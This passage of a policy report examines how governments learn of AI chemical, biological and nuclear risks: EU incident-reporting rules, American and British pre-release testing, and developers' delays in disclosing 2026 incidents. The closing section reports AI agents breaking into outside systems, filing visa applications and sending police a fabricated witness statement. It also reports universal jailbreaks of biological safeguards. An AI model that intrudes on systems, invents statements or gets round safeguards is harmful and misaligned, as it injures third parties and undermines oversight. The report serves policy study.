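| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
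| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The developer is therefore not late if weeks pass before anyone connects an illness to its chatbot. This trigger is clearer than the one in SB 53, which does not define "discover".

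These limits suit cyberattacks better than chemical or biological attacks. A company has two days to report damage to a power grid, but 15 days to report that its model helped make hundreds of people seriously ill, if none of them dies. Fifteen days is a long time in an outbreak. A responsible company would report "without undue delay" rather than wait for the limit.

The rule on stolen weights is clearly better than California's, because the AI Office should know of a theft within five days even if the thief has done nothing with the model.

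The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. It must also include any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

Neither a worrying test result nor a near miss counts as a serious incident, although a near miss may require the developer to update its Model Report. The chapter has no procedure for referring a dangerous user to the police.

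The law is not entirely clear on how serious an event must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which also reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The Commission considers it essential for companies to collect relevant information before an incident occurs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps with investigating an incident but does not clarify the reporting threshold.

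Specialists also disagree about whether the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was reportable. Hennis questions whether the law required OpenAI to report it (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). A fatal poisoning would probably be less disputed. The hard CBRN cases are those where the police stop an attack in time, or where nobody can tell how much the model contributed.

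### Who signed, and what the others must do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This makes no difference to CBRN reporting, because that chapter contains all the promises described above. Meta refused to sign.

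Meta still has to comply with the Act. Under Article 55, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta must test for systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it has not promised to deliver a Model Report when it releases a model. The AI Office can ask for its test results, but someone there has to know of a reason to ask.

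In return, signatories get an easier relationship with the regulator. Article 55 lets companies that follow harmonised standards be presumed to comply with the law. It does not extend this to companies that follow the code, and under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the benefit when it says signatories get a "presumption of conformity".

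### Enforcement since August 2026

A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut off the company's access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

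The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The power to evaluate matters most for a biological finding, because the AI Office could have its own specialists repeat the tests, whereas Cal OES has to rely on the developer's summary.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, while other requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mätzler says developers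 of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems under the Act, a company may ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It is therefore uncertain whether a developer could have refused to answer. The Commission can also make requests by formal decision, which would leave less doubt about whether a developer must answer.

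In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent them because it was not satisfied with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about that summer's hacking incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. The published accounts do not mention biological testing, so the AI Office's first questions appear to have been based more on the incidents in the news than on the full list of risks in the code.

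The same dispute exposed a legal uncertainty that also affects biology. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act could still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. But a biological evaluation that goes as planned affects no one outside the laboratory. The AI Office might therefore have difficulty compelling a developer to hand over its results before release, and would depend on the promises in the code.

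Employees and contractors can also report problems to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where people with inside knowledge can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The channel covers contractors, whom SB 53's new protections exclude, so a virologist on contract who thought a developer had played down a result could report it.

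### Who could judge a biological finding

The AI Office has started to recruit people who can understand what it receives. AP reported in July 2026 that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, and Mätzler mentions a new lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. The scientific panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). None of these sources says how many of these people know about weapons or infectious disease.

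The AI Office has mainly turned to contractors for CBRN expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Commission as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio has a similar contract with the American government. Because so few specialists are available, the AI Office may ask SecureBio to assess a Model Report that relies on SecureBio's own tests. The assessment could still be correct, but the AI Office should have at least one qualified reader who had no part in the original work.

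GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers' reports use such different methods, baselines and formats that officials cannot easily compare their biological results. It also finds that evaluations focus on ordinary public release and less consistently cover programmes that give vetted users fuller access, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5. Officials can see little of how companies monitor and escalate biological concerns before or after release.

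GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold, among other changes. The criticism is sound, although GovAI has an interest in the AI Office doing more of this work because it belongs to the FAR.AI consortium. A standard format would take little effort and would solve the problem of incompatible baselines, which the American schemes share.

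If the AI Office concluded that a new model gave novices serious help with biological weapons, national health ministries, public health laboratories and civil protection agencies would need to prepare. The chapter does not mention any of them. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national competent authorities, which for the AI Act are mainly product regulators. Model Reports go only to the AI Office, which must protect their contents under the Act's confidentiality rules.

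A worried official could contact colleagues in the Commission's departments for health emergencies and civil protection, who already deal with their counterparts in national governments. But the chapter does not make anyone responsible for this, and an official holding a company's trade secrets may hesitate to pass them on. The Commission could decide in advance which findings the AI Office should share, who should receive them in each country and how much of the report to include. A health ministry would need to know which hazard the finding concerns, what sort of person the model helps and how confident the testers are, but not the model's architecture or training methods.

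## Voluntary testing by the American and British institutes

A government that can test a frontier model itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public institute for this work. Several leading developers give the institutes access to models before release under voluntary agreements, as neither country requires it by law.

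Government testers choose their own questions, so their results do not depend on which tests a company thought worth running. They can also put the same questions to every company's models, which avoids the incompatible baselines that make developers' reports hard to compare. But they can test only what a company gives them, and only for as long as the company allows.

### From public promises to agreements

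Voluntary testing began with public promises that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. They said that their own staff and outsiders would test their models before release, including for biosecurity risks, and that they would share information about risks with governments and one another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither set of promises gave governments the right to examine a model, and companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them.

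The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made the arrangement more specific in August 2024, when it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". Its main work hardly changed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, and its new mandate still covered biosecurity and the misuse of chemistry. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

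On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies with agreements as every major American frontier lab, though Meta and Amazon are not among them.

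### What CAISI receives, and who sees the results

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, equivalent to the helpful-only versions that companies test themselves. Because developers may not do so every time, an official who reads that a model gave little help with chemistry needs to know whether the testers had such a version.

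Other agencies can take part, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from across the government who regularly give feedback on the evaluations. This improves on Biden's 2023 order, which sent test results to Commerce with no set route to the agencies that might need them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* listed only unclassified evaluations among CAISI's tasks in 2025.

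Developers do not have to act on what the testers find. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company could learn that its model gives novices substantial help with a weapon and release the model anyway. Ignoring a government warning could hurt the company in court or in Congress, but CAISI cannot delay a release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not break that number down by hazard or report any results. It is therefore good evidence that companies cooperate, but it gives little indication of how much CAISI knows about biological or chemical danger, or whether any company changed a model because of an evaluation.

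In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions that it developed with CAISI about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. About 30 frontier models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway, and they were not noticeably more willing to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low. Because the questions are ambiguous by design, a correct answer does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Scale keeps the questions private because the scores would be meaningless if developers trained models on them.

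### What the British institute has found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published figures from its own tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report covers models released up to October of that year. The institute had tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and it says that before the report it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

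The British institute's staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts at the start of 2024. By 2025 the best models scored roughly 61% in biology, about 60% higher than the experts' average, and models' chemistry scores were catching up.

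The results on troubleshooting are more relevant to a beginner whose experiment has failed. Experts averaged 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored nearly 90% higher, which implies a score above 80%. Every frontier model UK AISI was testing by then did better than the experts. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts for the first time on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. This matters because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong but can photograph it.

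UK AISI also tested people, and found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for a virology task compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, for example, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to about 54% of the AI group. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect. Staff also confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans written by models were feasible.

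The British evidence on whether beginners can carry out such work looks more worrying than the Boston trial by Hong and colleagues. In UK AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, whereas heavier users in Boston did no better at growing cells. But the British report gives no success rates or comparison group for these studies, and people who often consult a model may be more persistent. The Boston trial is the stronger evidence until UK AISI publishes more.

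None of these tests follows someone from a first question to a usable weapon. Steph Guerra, who built up the American government's capacity to evaluate models while at NIST and now works at the research organisation RAND, calls such tests "snapshots" in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026). She says it is really hard to test the risk along the whole path to an attack. UK AISI's results are best read as evidence that a lack of expert advice is becoming less of a barrier.

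The institute also tests safeguards, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It has examined the biological safeguards of several products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Jailbreaks now take more work to find, at least for the best-defended models. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Getting past those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack.

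Seven hours is about one working day, though the institute expects that a novice would need much longer. The improvement is also uneven. UK AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biology, and simple, well-known tricks still worked on some recent models. A minister who heard that safeguards had become 40 times stronger could wrongly assume that this applied to chemical weapons or to every company.

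The public report combines results across models and does not rank companies, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. As a result, a health official could learn from it that the best models surpass experts, but not which models those are or whether they had strong safeguards. The institute separately assesses models against companies' own thresholds, and this work can directly influence a company's decision, as with the chemical analysis of Claude Opus 4.

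### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that added a second American route for testing models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

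BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for question sets and expert red-teaming. Under the European code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, so the American window leaves almost no time to discuss a result, fix the model and test it again. It is also too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Boston.

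The order's main weakness for CBRN is that it focuses on cyber capabilities and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is very good at hacking will often be good at biology too, since both improve with general ability. But the order gives officials no basis for selecting a model for its biological capabilities, and a specialised biological model would probably never qualify.

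The framework itself may be broader. Officials completed it in August 2026 and went over it with companies on 4 August. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but the sources said the framework does not clearly define either that phrase or "state-of-the-art". Under the framework, developers would restrict their employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These precautions would reduce the risk of theft or insider misuse. Companies that attended the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

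Several officials would take part in each review, with no single office in charge. This could bring in biologists, whom the NSA lacks, but it could also leave nobody responsible for telling the health department about a biological result. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the final product, but when the company has the least time to change it.

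Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. RAND's researchers found that several were comparable in ability to the leading closed models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. UK AISI cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the closed frontier. If that holds for biology, a finding about a closed model also gives officials a rough warning of when people might be able to download the same ability without safeguards. This is a good reason to test closed models early and to test open ones as well, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

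Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the extensive procedures it creates. The law firm also calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks CAISI's work. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and Commerce has only a consulting role through NIST. There are therefore now two federal channels, and CAISI's has the clearer connection to chemistry and biology.

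The administration has since widened its stated concerns. Companies signed a voluntary accord in September that names biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

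### Nuclear weapons, where only the government knows the answers

Voluntary agreements have an advantage over a reporting duty when the risk involves nuclear weapons. Secrecy prevents companies from fully judging a model's answers about these weapons, and a law cannot make them report information they are not allowed to have.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shows how such a partnership can operate. In April 2024, the agency's staff began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would help with weapons. Axios reported that November that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By then, the agency was also due to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

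When the NNSA and Anthropic built the filter described in the first section, the agency could not share classified material and the company had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore supplied a list of warning signs and example prompts, which gave Anthropic a usable version of what the agency had learned without revealing the secrets behind it. Anthropic used these to generate hundreds of artificial queries, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the filter. The NNSA checked the filter's labels, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process.

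The test results reported earlier, 94.8% of weapons queries caught with no false alarms, come from a fairly small test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts it at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic says the filter labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since the filter missed 5.2% of the weapons queries but was wrong on only 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been weapons queries. That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

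Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so a false-alarm rate of just 1% would flag 100 of every 10,000 innocent conversations, possibly many more than the number of real attempts. Anthropic found false alarms in live use and dealt with them through a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together for context. The filter also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. At the time of the announcement in August 2025, it covered only part of Claude's traffic.

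The partnership has two limits as a source of reports. Its published results describe how well the filter works, but the NNSA's findings about what the models can do remain secret. Reporting still serves its purpose for the federal government, which has those findings, but officials in American states and other countries do not have them. The work also began with one company, Anthropic. It offered its method to others through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, but any company that adopted the method would still need the NNSA's help.

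The Forum also has a more general channel, an agreement its members signed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The last category is close to what is known in this field as a capability finding. If one company finds that a new training method unexpectedly improves its model's help with weapons, it can warn rivals who may be about to use the same method. This could contain the danger faster than any regulator could. But the agreement is between companies, and a warning that stays among them cannot help a government prepare hospitals or restrict a material.

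### Should testing stay voluntary?

Voluntary testing can start quickly. CAISI and its predecessor signed agreements without waiting for Congress or a long rulemaking, and NIST says the new agreements leave room to respond as AI changes. By contrast, Commerce had not finished its 2024 reporting rule when Trump revoked the order it was based on.

Supporters can also argue that companies are more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A developer takes a legal and commercial risk when it hands over a model without safeguards and discusses its weaknesses. It may take that risk more readily with a scientific institute than with a regulator that could fine it over the findings. UK AISI's results offer some support for this argument, because companies let its staff break their safeguards and then let the institute publish that it had done so, without naming them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing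 Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also worked since March 2026 with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. This work could make companies more willing to share.

But candour is only useful if the company takes part. Under the June order a company can decline without penalty, as The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* notes. The companies with the weakest safeguards may also be the least willing to let the government test their models. If a company declines, officials can still test public products without permission, as the Government Accountability Office did in a covert exercise outside the CBRN field described in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). But by then the model is available to everyone, and officials are testing it with its safeguards on.

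The government can weaken the arrangement too. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it or change its priorities. In spring 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth outlined a six-month withdrawal of Anthropic's tools from government. Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, which suggests that technical staff can keep working during a political dispute, though it would be unwise to count on that in a biological emergency.

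Secrecy is a harder objection to assess. Testers have good reasons to hide their questions, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about which models qualify, how long testing lasts and who receives the results. But the White House had not published its framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that even American allies outside the process would have to guess how it works.

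The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The centres it names were chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so reviewers of CBRN assessments would need to include people with biological and chemical expertise.

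Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory, which would address refusals but might make developers less candid. A more modest change would keep participation voluntary and have CAISI publish, for each model, whether the developer provided access, whether the testers had a version without safeguards and which of the four hazards they examined. None of this information would help an attacker. State officials could then distinguish a model that testers had found safe in chemistry from one that nobody had tested for chemical risk.

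## What the 2026 AI agent incidents showed about prompt notification

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves, had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. None of these incidents involved CBRN weapons, but they show how long developers took to tell governments and victims about a serious event. This is harder to learn from private reports of biological findings, which leave little public record.

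Blank cells in the table mark dates that do not appear in the main public accounts.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to government or victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
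| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January | August | | 9 September |
| Anthropic test model submits 20 US visa applications, in May and August | | 8 October | 9 October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

### The Medicare portal

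OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's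 AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

About 92 days therefore passed between the breach and the Prime Minister's office learning of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting, because such deadlines normally start when the company becomes aware of the breach. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. California's incident rules would probably not have applied, because the breach injured nobody.

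Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports, but he accepted that they should have gone directly to ministers.

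Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds, in OpenAI's defence, that the company had wanted more facts before it reported the breach and that Australia might never have found it without the company's email. The second point is fair, since Services Australia began investigating only after reading the email. But it also makes the delay worse, because nobody in Australia could fix the flaw while only OpenAI knew about it.

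Kwon said the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". It now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact, and tells the affected party before it fully understands what happened. KBC reports that this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The company improved within weeks, which suggests the earlier delay came mostly from a lack of procedures. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

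### Anthropic's notices

Anthropic reported its incidents much more quickly after finding them, but it also took months to find them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The next day it identified three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, the earliest of them in April. It sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

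In August, while assembling records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had missed. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also had to change its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

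Notifying quickly was still the better choice, because an organisation that learned of an intrusion in July could secure its systems without waiting for Anthropic to determine why the model had acted as it did. But a quick first notice needs to separate what the company observed from its interpretation, and the company has to correct the notice later.

Anthropic first looked for break-ins and only later for less serious behaviour, which it described in a report on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says the company had briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. One was the State Department, which had received 19 visa applications from a test model in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications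 to 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to 2026. Depending on which is right, the department learned of them about two months or more than a year later. The department had not processed any of the 20 applications.

The dates are clearer in the Philadelphia case, where Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police through a web form. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police nine days later, compared with three days for the July break-ins. The company said the impact of the newly reported cases was minimal and that Claude seemed to have been producing example content without meaning to deceive anyone. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic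 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic ranked these cases by seriousness before the police or the State Department knew they existed, and the police considered them much more serious than the company did. A company can reasonably deal with its most serious cases first, but recipients can't dispute its assessment until it notifies them.

### The White House accord and the demand for notice

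The Trump administration first responded to that summer's incidents with a voluntary one-page accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed on 29 September. It commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by the company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Neither account mentions a deadline for telling the government about such incidents.

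On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. He had told the government to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office.

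On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the Force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. The following week its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

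The Force has no legal power to compel any of this. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that no statute gives it authority. PJ Media reports that the October statement named no penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying reports by Anadolu and Axios, adds that there was no word on how officials would check compliance.

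Other federal laws fill only part of the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. Various state and federal laws require notice when personal information leaks. The FTC can also pursue a company that misleads people about the safety of its products. In his other job, Ferguson could therefore act against a company that hid a known danger while advertising its model as safe, but a late report is not in itself deceptive.

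In practice, large developers have good reasons to comply. They want government contracts and favourable policy, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year showed how a dispute with the administration can harm a company. This pressure is weaker on small developers with no federal business, and it could disappear if the administration lost interest.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its task reportedly includes recommending how companies should report incidents and how Washington should respond (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, one of which is biosecurity and dual-use applications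 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg (cited by Stan).

Michael's job is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". Including jailbreaks is promising for CBRN risk, because a universal jailbreak of a model's biological safeguards would be worth reporting before anyone had used it to cause harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident would normally leave out such a jailbreak. "Other issues" could cover worrying biological test results, if Michael chooses to include them.

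On 3 December the Force and the signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

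These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can see whether a company has named an auditor. An auditor with access to a company's logs might also find an incident the company had missed or kept quiet about. But CNA's account gives no date for Michael's reporting system and no time limit for notices. The controls it describes are meant to detect models that enter systems unexpectedly. They could all miss a model that answers a user's questions about a biological weapon, even though the accord names biosecurity.

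### Applying this to biological findings

The causes of these delays could also delay reports of a biological finding. Both companies discovered old breaches only because the Hugging Face break-in prompted them to look. A developer that tests for biological uplift only before a major release could similarly go months without knowing what an updated model can do. OpenAI also waited because it wanted more facts. The temptation to wait is stronger in biology, where the facts may never be complete. A developer should tell the government about a result as soon as it can no longer rule out the danger, and should state the uncertainty rather than wait for proof.

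The choice of recipient matters just as much. OpenAI's email reached an agency that could fix the flaw, but through an inbox that staff checked once a day. A biological result sent to a general address at a commerce department might sit there longer, because the person who opened it might not recognise its importance. Each side needs a named contact who has agreed in advance to answer calls. The two sides also need to agree on who may publish what, and when. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. An early announcement about a biological weakness could also reveal to attackers which model to use.

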